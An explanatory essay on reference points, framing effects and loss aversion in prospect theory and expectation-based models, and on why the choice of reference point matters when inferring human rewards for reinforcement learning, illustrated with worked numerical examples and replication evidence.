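# Reference points and framing in models of human utility built on a designer's rewards and penalties

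## Utility, reward and the line between gain and loss

A reference point is the level against which a person judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. *Reference dependence*, a teaching text on behavioural economics, gives the example of an employee who hoped for a 10 percent raise and may see a 5 percent raise as a loss. A colleague who hoped for nothing would see the same raise as a gain. Psychologists and economists study reference points because they affect what people choose and can shift when the same outcomes are described differently. When the description alone changes a choice, economists call this a framing effect. Reference points also matter in computer science, because programs that infer what people want need a model of how people choose. In many such models, the line between gain and loss is wherever the designer put zero.

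### Expected utility

The standard theory of choice under risk draws no line between gain and loss. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Roughly, the axioms require that the person can rank any two gambles, never ranks gambles in a circle, treats no outcome as so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the choice, and does not reverse a preference when both options are mixed with the same third gamble.

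The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of u. If u is replaced with k·u + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number, the expected utility E of each gamble becomes k·E + c, because the probabilities add up to 1. The order of the gambles therefore stays the same. For example, a coin flip between utilities 0 and 10 has expected utility 5, so it ranks above a sure outcome with utility 4. Adding 100 to every utility changes these values to 105 and 104, and subtracting 7 instead changes them to −2 and −3. The coin flip ranks higher each time, and the negative numbers don't mean that anything bad has happened to the person. Temperature scales are similar, since 0 degrees Celsius and 0 degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures and neither marks an absence of heat.

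Economists also usually apply u to what a person ends up with. Suppose two people each finish the year with $30,000, but one expected $20,000 and the other expected $40,000. On the standard account, both get a utility of u($30,000), regardless of what they expected.

### Rewards and penalties

Researchers who use reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error, work with a quantity closely related to utility, called reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of situations (states), actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function, which gives the number a decision-maker receives for taking an action in a state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule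 for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In chess, the designer can award 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Designers often call negative rewards penalties.

As an example, a designer gives a delivery robot 10 for bringing a parcel to the door, −1 for each minute on the way and −15 for dropping the parcel. The zero of the reward, meaning the outcome the designer scores as 0, is making no trip. The robot can cross a crowded hall in 3 minutes, with a 1 in 10 chance of dropping the parcel at the end, or go around the building in 7 minutes with no risk. Without discounting, the hall yields a total of 7 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, an average of 4.5. The long way yields 3 for certain, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the hall.

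As explained above, adding a constant to these totals does not change how the policies rank. The same holds if the designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step of a task that never ends, because with discount factor β every policy's total rises by c/(1 − β). The ranking can change if the robot can affect when the task ends, since a large enough bonus per step would give it a higher total for working slowly.

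For many tasks, nobody knows what the reward function should be. Rawat and Rust use an example from earlier work, training a robot to scramble an egg, which has no obvious scoring rule. One remedy is to infer what people value from how they act. This is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the behaviour is a sequence of actions. Reward inference is already used on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

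Reward inference needs a human model, which is an assumed link between what a person values and what the person does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which a better account of people's uncertainty or mistakes led to better inferences about their rewards. In the robot example, suppose the designer does not know how bad a dropped parcel is, hands the remote control to the parcel's owner, and sees the owner go the long way. If the owner maximises expected reward, the hall must be worth less than 3, so the penalty for dropping the parcel must be more than 30. That estimate may be wrong if the owner chooses in some other way.

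### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is the best-known alternative to expected utility as a description of real choices. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* after a critique of the standard account. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, which is also the source of the numbers that follow. They divide a choice into a framing phase, in which a person forms a picture of the options and their outcomes, followed by a valuation phase, in which the person assigns each option a value and picks accordingly.

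What gets valued is the difference between an outcome x and the reference point r. With r written out, the value function is

v(x) = (x − r)^a when x is at or above r

v(x) = −λ(r − x)^a when x is below r

When the exponent a is less than 1, each further dollar of gain or loss relative to r matters less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. The factor λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss over a gain of equal size. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

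Let r be $500. An outcome of $600 is a gain of $100, and its value is 100^0.88, or about 57.5. An outcome of $400 is a loss of $100, and its value is −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. A gain of $200 has a value of about 105.9, so the second $100 adds only 48.4. The curve looks like a stretched S with a kink at r. It flattens in both directions away from r and is steeper for losses.

The S shape makes a person with this value function avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. A sure gain of 100 (57.5) is better than an even chance of gaining 200 (half of 105.9, or 53), but a sure loss of 100 (−129.5) is worse than an even chance of losing 200 (−119).

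Prospect theory also bends probabilities. In place of a probability p, Tversky and Kahneman use a decision weight

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

with g = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.19, 0.50 gets 0.42, and 0.90 gets 0.71. Small chances count for too much and large ones for too little. If a gamble has several possible gains, the best one gets the weight of its own probability. Each lower gain gets the weight of "this much or more" minus the weight of "more than this". Losses work the same way, starting from the worst.

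The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble beside a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The point where the student switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median student valued an even chance of winning $200 at $76, and a 1 percent chance of winning $200 at $10, five times its average payoff. The data were noisy. When a student saw the same gamble on another day, the two cash equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. It would be a mistake to treat 0.88 and 2.25, which are typical values for a small and unusual group, as constants for people in general.

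The evidence for a kink at the reference point is more direct. When the students were asked how large a gain would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202. In another problem, one coin flip paid −$20 or $50, and a second paid −$50 or an amount the students chose to make the two flips equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so a loss $30 larger required a gain $62 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, which turned all the losses into gains. Now lowering the worst outcome by $30 required raising the best outcome by only $29. A utility function over final wealth can't easily explain that result, because $70 is a trivial change in anyone's wealth. A value function with a kink at zero explains it easily, because adding $70 put every outcome on the same side of the kink.

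A reference point does not by itself contradict expected utility. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, point out that if the reference point r stays fixed and people do not distort probabilities, prospect theory reduces to expected utility with an unusually shaped utility curve. The two theories differ when r changes between choices that offer the same final outcomes.

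### From values to choices

Real people do not choose the better option every time, and a human model has to allow for that. The usual device is the logistic rule, which computer scientists also call the Boltzmann or softmax rule. If option i has value V(i), the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(V(i)/σ) / [the sum of exp(V(j)/σ) over all options j]

σ (sigma) sets the amount of noise. The person nearly always takes the best option when σ is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this model the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference. They multiply the values by a "rationality constant", which is equal to 1/σ.

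Economists and computer scientists reached this formula by different routes. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but their choices depend partly on passing influences that no observer can see. If those influences follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logistic rule. In the computer scientists' version, the decision-maker gets a bonus for varying its behaviour.

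Adding a constant to all the values still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged under this rule, because the constant cancels. Multiplying all the values by 3 does change the probabilities, unless σ triples too. Noisy choices therefore show how large the gap between two options is relative to the noise, which a ranking of the options does not show.

### The missing r

Suppose the robot's owner has Tversky and Kahneman's median value function and judges each trip by its total reward. The true penalty for dropping the parcel is 15, and σ is 1. Valuing a trip also requires a reference point, and the table shows results for two candidates. The calculations use plain probabilities instead of decision weights to keep the arithmetic short.

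| How the owner values a trip | Hall | Long way | Chance of choosing the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, no reference point | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18% |
| Value function with r = 0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Value function with r = 10 | −9.5 | −12.5 | 5% |

With r = 0, the only possible loss is a dropped parcel, and loss aversion counts so heavily against the hall that the owner prefers the long way. With r = 10, the owner takes a delivered parcel for granted and feels every minute of waiting as a loss. The long way is a sure loss of 7, while the hall offers a 90 percent chance of losing only 3, so the owner prefers to gamble on the hall. Both preferences hold with the 1992 decision weights, though the one for the hall is narrow. The rewards, the exponent and the loss aversion are the same in both rows.

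Prospect theory does not settle which row is right. In their 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman measured gains and losses from a neutral outcome of no change in money, so they had already chosen a reference point when they estimated λ. They treated that choice as part of the framing phase, and wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available".

The problem of setting the reference point r is older than prospect theory. According to the summary of a talk at the Oxford Mathematical Institute, the economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper "The Utility of Wealth" accounts for both risk-seeking and risk-avoidance by making utility depend on how far a person's wealth departs from its customary level. Customary wealth serves as r. Markowitz saw that it could differ from present wealth and wished for a formula to calculate it. Baillon and colleagues quote him as admitting, "But I do not have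 such a rule and formula." They add that Nicholas Barberis, reviewing the literature in 2013, still counted the formation of the reference point among the key challenges in applying prospect theory.

Economists have since proposed several rules for setting the reference point, such as using the status quo or a person's recent expectations. Without a fixed rule, a theorist can pick r after seeing the data, and Baillon and colleagues complain that this freedom makes a rigorous test of the theory impossible. Reward inference has the same problem. Someone who sees the robot's owner go the long way may conclude that the owner's penalty for a dropped parcel is more than 30 and that the owner weighs gains and losses equally. But a penalty of 15, a λ of 2.25 and a reference point at 0 would also explain the trip.

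## How descriptions and starting amounts reverse people's choices

Psychologists can't observe a reference point directly, so they look for its effects. They write two versions of a choice with the same final outcomes and change only what people are likely to compare those outcomes with. Someone who cares only about final outcomes should choose the same way in both versions, but many people choose differently.

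### The same money from two starting amounts

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper contains a simple pair of this kind. In Problem 11, people imagined that they had just received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a sure 500 more and a 50 percent chance of 1,000 more. In Problem 12, a different group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000. The stakes were hypothetical but large, since the amounts were in Israeli pounds and the median Israeli household then took home about 3,000 a month.

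| | Problem 11 | Problem 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gift before the choice | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sure option | gain 500, ending 1,500 richer | lose 500, ending 1,500 richer |
| Gamble | gain 1,000 or nothing, ending 2,000 or 1,000 richer | lose 1,000 or nothing, ending 1,000 or 2,000 richer |
| Share choosing the sure option | 84% | 31% |
| Share choosing the gamble | 16% | 69% |

Both groups faced the same choice between being 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. A utility function over final wealth can predict either caution or risk-taking here, depending on its curvature, but the same function can't predict caution in Problem 11 and risk-taking in Problem 12.

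Prospect theory explains the reversal in three steps. First, people set the gift aside, because they keep it whichever option they pick, and take their position after the gift as the reference point. Next, they treat each outcome as a gain or a loss from that point, so Problem 11 contains only gains and Problem 12 only losses. Finally, because of diminishing sensitivity, the second 500 gained or lost matters less to them than the first. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values from 1992 (an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25), a gain of 500 has a value of 237 and a gain of 1,000 has a value of 437. Half of 437 is 218, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the sure 500. In Problem 12, the sure loss has a value of −534 and the gamble −491, so it predicts that they will prefer the gamble. The 1992 decision weights widen both gaps, because a 50 percent chance has a weight of only 0.42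 for gains and 0.45 for losses.

Choices reverse only if the reference point moves. The next table shows the value of the same final outcomes measured from four possible reference points, again with plain probabilities.

| Reference point, relative to wealth before the gift | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 624 | 620 | Sure option |
| 1,000 | 237 | 218 | Sure option |
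| 1,500 | 0 | −148 | Sure option |
| 2,000 | −534 | −491 | Gamble |

A person whose reference point was always their wealth before the gift would take the sure option in both problems. So would a person whose reference point was the best sure amount, which is 1,500 in both. Any rule that sets the reference point using only the final outcomes on offer gives the same point in Problems 11 and 12, so it predicts the same choice in both. The majority answers fit a reference point that includes the gift.

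Loss aversion plays no part in the preference for the gamble in Problem 12. The factor λ multiplies the values of the sure loss and the gamble alike, so prospect theory predicts that people will choose the gamble whether λ is 1 or 5. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, state the general rule that λ cancels when every outcome is a loss and can be measured only with options that mix gains and losses.

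### Lives saved and lives lost

In Problems 11 and 12 the imagined gift differs, even though the final amounts match. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, went further and changed only the wording. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

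- Program A: "200 people will be saved."
- Program B: a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one.

Another group of 155 read the same story with these options:

- Program C: "400 people will die."
- Program D: one chance in three of no deaths, and two chances in three of 600 deaths.

Programs A and C have the same result, as do B and D. In the first group, 72 percent chose A, the certain option, but in the second, 78 percent chose D, the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

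The word "saved" invites a comparison with 600 deaths, which makes every survivor a gain, while "die" invites a comparison with no deaths, which makes every victim a loss. If the 1992 values for money also applied to lives, saving 200 people would have a value of 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 would have a value of 93. The value of 400 certain deaths would be −439, and that of a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths would be −418. These differences are modest and don't measure how people value lives, but they show that the curve bends in the direction needed to favor the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. If the curve were a straight line on each side of the reference point, and people used plain probabilities, A would tie with B and C with D, so the wording would not reverse the preference.

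Separate reference points can also lead people to make plainly bad choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In the first, 84 percent chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87 percent chose a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73 percent who made both popular choices had in effect chosen a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options, which only 3 percent chose together, combine into a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. A modified version of the two-decision problem with real payoffs produced a pattern similar to the original.

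A framing effect doesn't always mean that the reference point has shifted, though. Tversky and Kahneman also offered people a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and 78 percent took the $30. For another group, they divided both probabilities by four, making the choice a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent preferred the $45. A third group got the same reduced chances, described as a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75 percent chance of ending the game with nothing, and the second offered the sure $30 or the 80 percent chance of $45. People had to choose between those two options before the game began, and 74 percent chose the $30.

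Every outcome in these three problems is a gain or nothing, measured from the same starting point. People treated the probabilities differently, and seem to have judged the two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage. A modeller who explained this reversal by changing the reference point r would be fitting the wrong parameter.

### Do the results replicate?

The original experiments were small and most respondents were students, so later replications matter. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, 36 research teams reran 13 well-known effects with a common procedure. Klein et al., who released the data, list the 1981 paper's gain and loss framing among the 13. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports that ten of the effects replicated consistently, and that it mattered little whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or inside or outside the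 United States. The disease problem replicated, but with a distinctly smaller effect than in 1981.

FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists four attempts to replicate *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful, but at least two of them did not test the disease problem. One studied how people value information they already own, and the other, the second Many Labs project, tested another problem from the 1981 paper. A 2021 experiment by Otterbring and colleagues provides more direct evidence, since it reproduced the reversal with both a real and a hypothetical disease.

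In the summer of 2019, an international team ran an even broader test of Problems 11 and 12. The team gave 17 of the 1979 problems, including these two, to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, and scaled the money to local incomes. Each person answered all 17 in random order, so everyone saw both the gift of 1,000 and the gift of 2,000. The contrast between the two problems reappeared in all 19 countries. Across all the problems, 77 percent of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

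The same data give weaker support to the general idea that people avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. The team tested this by flipping the sign of the outcomes, so that a chance of winning 4,000 became a chance of losing 4,000. Some flipped pairs reversed people's choices as expected in every country. One pair, which compared a 20 percent chance of 4,000 with a 25 percent chance of 3,000, did so in only 16 percent of the countries, because people overall split almost evenly in both versions. Whether a change of reference point reverses the majority's choice evidently depends on the gamble.

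Prospect theory could account for 91 percent of the choices in the 19-country data, against about 44 percent for expected utility. This comparison is somewhat biased toward prospect theory, which has more parameters to adjust and, in some version, fits any pattern that expected utility fits. The stronger evidence is that the contrasts went in the direction Kahneman and Tversky had reported forty years earlier.

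### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers disagree much more about loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They estimated the average at 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This suggests that a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain, which is a little less than the 2.25 times that many economists still take from the 1992 experiment.

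The estimates vary widely. In the 2021 version of their analysis, Brown and colleagues report a median of only 1.69, with a long tail of high values pulling up the mean. About 94 percent of the estimates were above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally. They also describe two narrower meta-analyses with results below that mean. One covered 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. The other reanalyzed the raw data from 17 articles on gambles, fitting a single version of prospect theory to all of them, and found 1.31.

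How common loss aversion is also seems to depend on who takes part. Researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans in three representative samples, with real money at stake, and found that around half were "loss tolerant", meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative average payoff. Experts had predicted that far more people would be loss averse, and earlier experiments, mostly with students, had put the share at 70 to 90 percent. In the surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which would help explain why student samples show so much of it.

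David Gal and Derek Rucker doubt that loss aversion is a general principle. They argue that much of the evidence for it comes from people keeping what they have, such as owners who ask more for a mug than buyers will pay and investors who stay with their current plan. Inertia would produce the same behaviour even if losses weighed no more than gains. Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman propose another alternative to loss aversion, that a possible loss makes people more attentive. In their experiments, small losses sometimes led people to choose the option with the higher average payoff more often, even when that option contained the losses and loss aversion should have pushed people away from it. Yechiam's work also suggests that loss aversion appears mainly when the losses are large. Mrkva and colleagues replied to the critics with five further samples in which they found loss aversion, and its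 size varied predictably from person to person.

Much of the dispute over loss aversion does not affect the case for reference points. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, agree with Gal and Rucker that loss aversion is less firmly established than people assume, but they defend the broader claim that a reference point makes people more sensitive to changes in value. In their view, research on how people compare themselves with others, pursue goals and imagine what might have been supports that claim but not loss aversion. They add that the status quo is not always neutral and that a person may use several reference points at once. A single fixed r cannot represent either possibility.

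The reversals in Problems 11 and 12 and the disease problem don't depend on loss aversion. The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels from the losing side of each problem, so a person with no loss aversion could still reverse. Inertia doesn't explain the reversals either, because none of the options amounts to doing nothing. A designer who responds to the dispute over loss aversion by setting λ to 1 therefore still needs a reference point r, because its position affects choices as long as the value curve bends on either side of it.

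### Rival explanations

Some critics accept that the reversals occur but deny that reference points cause them. David Mandel, for example, suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as "at least 200", just as "I have $20" doesn't rule out having $25. A and C would then describe different outcomes. Suppose readers of A expect 250 survivors on average, while readers of C take it to mean at least 400 deaths and expect 450. Each gamble averages 200 survivors and 400 deaths, so someone who wanted to save as many people as possible would choose A over B and D over C, as the majorities did.

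The obvious test is to write "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". Mandel reported that this wording eliminated the framing effect or at least greatly weakened it. Joe and Leif (2013) found that the effect survived this wording in their own replication, which they describe in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Mandel's reading also explains little about Problems 11 and 12, because few people would take a sure loss of 500 to mean a loss of 500 or more.

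Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised a deeper objection, which they call information leakage. Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. In experiments with glasses of water, people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had earlier been full, and listeners inferred from that description that it had been. A doctor who says that 200 people will be saved may likewise be signalling that everyone expects mass death, or that the programme is a good one. If listeners pick up such signals, it is sensible for them to change their choice when the wording changes.

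Information leakage probably accounts for part of the effect in everyday life, where the speaker often knows more than the listener. It is a less convincing explanation for Problems 11 and 12, which state every amount and probability, so the wording can hint at little else. In the 2019 replication, people also saw both versions within a few minutes of each other, from the same source. Information leakage is itself partly an account of how reference points form. Speakers in the water experiments described the glass relative to what it used to contain, and listeners worked out the speaker's reference point from the description. Leakage does cast doubt on the charge that these choices are irrational, which bears on whether a framed choice should count as evidence of a person's welfare.

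The most radical challenge came from the economist Ryan Oprea's 2024 paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. Oprea described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes, each containing some amount of money. In the ordinary version, a computer opens one box at random and the participant receives what is inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant receives the average of all the boxes. If 10 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery offers a 10 percent chance of $25, while the mirror pays $2.50 for certain. Anyone who does the arithmetic should value the mirror at $2.50, whatever their attitude to risk.

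Many participants overvalued mirrors when few boxes were full and undervalued them when many were, which is how people treat small and large probabilities in lotteries. Oprea also found what looked like loss aversion in mirrors where nobody could lose anything. People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors tended to show them strongly in lotteries too. Oprea concluded that much of what economists attribute to a taste for or against risk comes from mistakes people make when a calculation is hard.

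Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and objected that many participants had not understood the task, noting that three quarters had missed at least one comprehension question. Participants who had missed none valued mirrors at close to what the mirrors paid, while their valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory, so the resemblance between the two largely disappeared. On this view, the typical error was to mistake a mirror for a lottery. The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that prospect theory describes nothing but miscalculation. It doesn't rule out that complexity contributes to the patterns, since people who answer every comprehension question correctly are probably also better than average at working out what a lottery is worth.

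Even if Oprea is right that complexity explains the bend in the value curve, the explanation still needs a reference point. Imagine a person who finds the gambles hard to evaluate and cautiously values each one closer to zero than it is worth. In Problem 11, the chance of winning 1,000 would seem worth less than 500, so this person would take the sure gain. In Problem 12, the chance of losing 1,000 would seem less bad than losing 500, so the person would gamble. This reproduces the observed reversal without any special taste for risk, but only if the person calculates from the position after the gift. Someone who worked in final amounts would face the same calculation in both problems and make the same mistake, so their choice would not reverse.

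### Choosing a zero in an argument

Calling a zero outcome a loss instead of a win can make a gamble more appealing. In one experiment, 761 people chose between £10 for sure and a 1 in 5 chance of £90, knowing that one participant would play for real money. Some read that the gamble would otherwise "win £0", and others that it would "lose £0". More people took the gamble when the zero was described as a loss, presumably because they compared losing £0 with worse losses and winning £0 with better prizes. The effect was small, and most people preferred the £10 under either label.

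Two posts on the forum LessWrong discuss the choice of a zero point in moral and political argument. *Choosing the Zero Point*, written by orthonormal in 2020, opens with an essay by Rob Bensinger that persuaded orthonormal to eat much less meat. Other essays had made the same arguments but condemned their readers, while Bensinger presented helping animals as a rare opportunity to do good. The difference shouldn't matter to a perfect utilitarian, because moving the zero of a utility function changes no decision. According to the post, it matters to humans because they treat the world they deal with every day as neutral. When they learn of vast suffering they hadn't noticed before, they feel that they have dropped far below zero and respond with denial, guilt or despair.

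The post recommends moving the zero to the world as it now appears to be. The facts stay the same, but any help a person gives then counts as a gain instead of a partial repayment. Orthonormal admits that if bad things keep happening, a zero fixed at the present state soon leaves everyone below zero again. Orthonormal instead sets the zero at the course the world would take if a random person from a similar background were in orthonormal's place.

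*Setting the Zero Point* (2022) describes how the choice of zero point can be used to manipulate people. A fall from 87 to 80 is the same size as a fall from 2 to −5, but only the second crosses from good to bad. Speakers who want a change to look alarming can talk as if zero obviously lay between the old state and the new one, without arguing for it. In a strike, for example, both sides may agree on how many working days are lost but use different baselines. One side takes running trains and open hospitals as the baseline, so it sees the strikers as doing damage. The other takes decent pay and sick leave as the baseline, so it sees the damage as having begun long before the strike.

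Prospect theory roughly explains why the tactic might work. With the 1992 values, falling from 87 to 80 lowers a person's value by 3.6, while falling from 2 to −5 lowers it by 11.1, about three times as much. Unlike the reversals in Problems 11 and 12, this difference comes largely from loss aversion. With a λ of 1, the second fall would lower value by only 6.0, so the tactic should be weaker if the lower estimates of λ are right.

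Neither post reports an experiment, and real disputes make poor tests. The 2022 post also describes a quarrel over its author's withdrawal of thirty essays from LessWrong. The author saw this as a small subtraction from a large positive number, while the site's administrators saw it as breaking something. One reader objected that the two sides may not have been using the same scale, with the author counting useful essays and the administrators counting broken expectations. If so, changing the reference point would not have brought them closer. That doubt doesn't arise in Problems 11 and 12, because both groups are counting the same money.

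## Where people's reference points come from

In Problems 11 and 12, people seem to have measured gains and losses from the money they held after the imagined gift, which was the obvious reference point. An employee judging a pay rise has several possible reference points, such as last year's salary, the rise a manager hinted at, a personal target or a colleague's pay. Theories that use different reference points often predict different behaviour.

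### What people have and what they used to have

Most early work took the reference point to be the status quo. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, separates two versions of this idea, in which the reference point is either what a person has now or what the person will get by doing nothing. The two differ when, for example, an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object. Two experiments tried to tell the versions apart. One found only a preference for inaction, and the other found preferences for both inaction and the present state.

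If the reference point is the status quo, typical versions of prospect theory predict that people won't buy expensive insurance against modest losses. Suppose a person has a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. Measured from present wealth, both options contain only losses, so diminishing sensitivity favours taking the chance. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), point out that many people do buy such insurance. In one set of data on American homeowners, customers could pay about $100 more a year to cut their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Only about 5 percent made a claim in a given year, so the extra cover was worth about $25 on average, yet most customers in the data bought it.

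Past outcomes can also serve as reference points. Investors and homeowners are reluctant to sell for less than they paid. The purchase price matters if they judge a sale against it rather than against today's market price, because selling then means accepting a loss, while waiting offers a chance to break even. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that the price the owner expected to get matters more. An owner who bought in a booming market might then refuse to sell even at a small profit, and an investor who knew that a share was risky would be less tempted to gamble on its recovery.

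People also respond to prices they have only been told about. Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions*, set up experimental markets for a packet of pens that cost $11.99, but told participants in one market that it cost $5.95 and participants in another that it cost $19.95. Sellers asked for $6.20 in the first market and $14.98 in the second, while buyers offered $4.57 and $6.22. Some of the difference between the markets may reflect beliefs about quality, since a price also carries information about what a product is worth.

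In a 2011 experiment by Manel Baucells, Martin Weber and Frank Welfens, people saw a sequence of share prices and named the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The first and last prices influenced the answers most. A running average that gives older prices steadily less weight would not produce this pattern, because the first price would count least.

### Expectations as the reference point

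Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. Their theory adds two kinds of value. Consumption utility, m, is the value of an outcome in itself, and gain-loss utility, μ (mu), comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point. For final wealth w and reference wealth r, the total is

u(w given r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

In the simplest version, μ multiplies a gain by η (eta), the weight of gain-loss utility, and a loss by η times λ. For modest sums, m(w) is close to w. If η is 1 and λ is 3, each dollar above the reference point adds 2 (1 of consumption and 1 of gain), and each dollar below it takes away 4. Losses then count twice as much as gains overall, so a λ of 3 in this theory corresponds to a λ of about 2 in prospect theory.

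Since people are often unsure what will happen, the reference point can be a distribution of expected outcomes. The person compares the actual outcome with each outcome that might have happened, and weights each comparison by the probability of that possible outcome. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain of $50 and a loss of $50 at once.

Suppose that a person expects a coin flip that pays 100 or 0, and gets that coin flip. Comparing each possible payoff with each expected payoff gives four equally likely combinations.

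| Outcome | Compared with | Chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25% | None |
| 100 | 0 | 25% | Gain of 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 25% | Loss of 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | None |

The expected consumption utility is 50. With η at 1, the possible gain adds 25 and the possible loss subtracts 25λ, so the gamble is worth 75 − 25λ. That comes to 25 if λ is 2 and 0 if λ is 3. If λ is above 3, the person would turn down a free coin flip for 100 to avoid the disappointment of losing it.

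Kőszegi and Rabin defend this odd prediction. They cite the suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off, and an experiment in which people valued a gamble at less than its worst outcome. Other economists treat the prediction as a defect, and some cap their estimates of λ at 3 to avoid it.

The theory explains the insurance puzzle better. A person who has planned to pay the $55 premium doesn't feel it as a loss. Relative to that plan, going without insurance means an even chance of losing $45 or gaining $55, so someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will buy the insurance. If the same risk surprises a person who expected to pay nothing, then, like prospect theory, the theory predicts that the person will take the chance.

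### When expectations must match the choice

Using expectations this way is circular, because people's choices depend on what they expect, which in turn depends on what they plan to choose. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this by requiring a personal equilibrium, a plan that a person would still want to carry out after coming to expect it.

Dean illustrates this with a pair of earmuffs, counting only gain-loss utility. Say the earmuffs are worth $10 to a shopper whose λ is 2. A shopper who expects to buy them would feel their absence as a loss worth $20, so they buy at any price below $20. A shopper who expects to go home without them would feel the payment as a loss, so they buy only below $5. At $12, the shopper prefers to do whichever they expected, so buying and not buying are both personal equilibria, and the shopper's tastes don't determine which one occurs.

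The same reasoning applies to the coin flip for 100 or 0. The table shows the sure amount that would be exactly as attractive as the coin flip when η is 1.

| What the person compares outcomes with | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the status quo) | 50 | 50 |
| The sure amount, which the person expected | 40 | 33 |
| The coin flip, which the person expected | 50 | 50 |
| Whichever option the person commits to early | 25 | 0 |

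People who expected the coin flip demand a larger sure amount to give it up than people who expected a sure amount need to turn the flip down. Expecting a risk therefore makes a person more willing to take it, which a status quo reference point doesn't predict.

The last row describes a decision made so early that the person's expectations adjust to it before the outcome arrives, as with most insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin call this a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. Suppose the sure amount is 30 and λ is 2. People who could commit early would take the 30, because the coin flip is worth only 25 to someone who expects it. If they can still change their minds at the last moment, they will switch to the coin flip, since 30 is less than 40. They foresee this, so they expect the coin flip and end up with the option worth 25.

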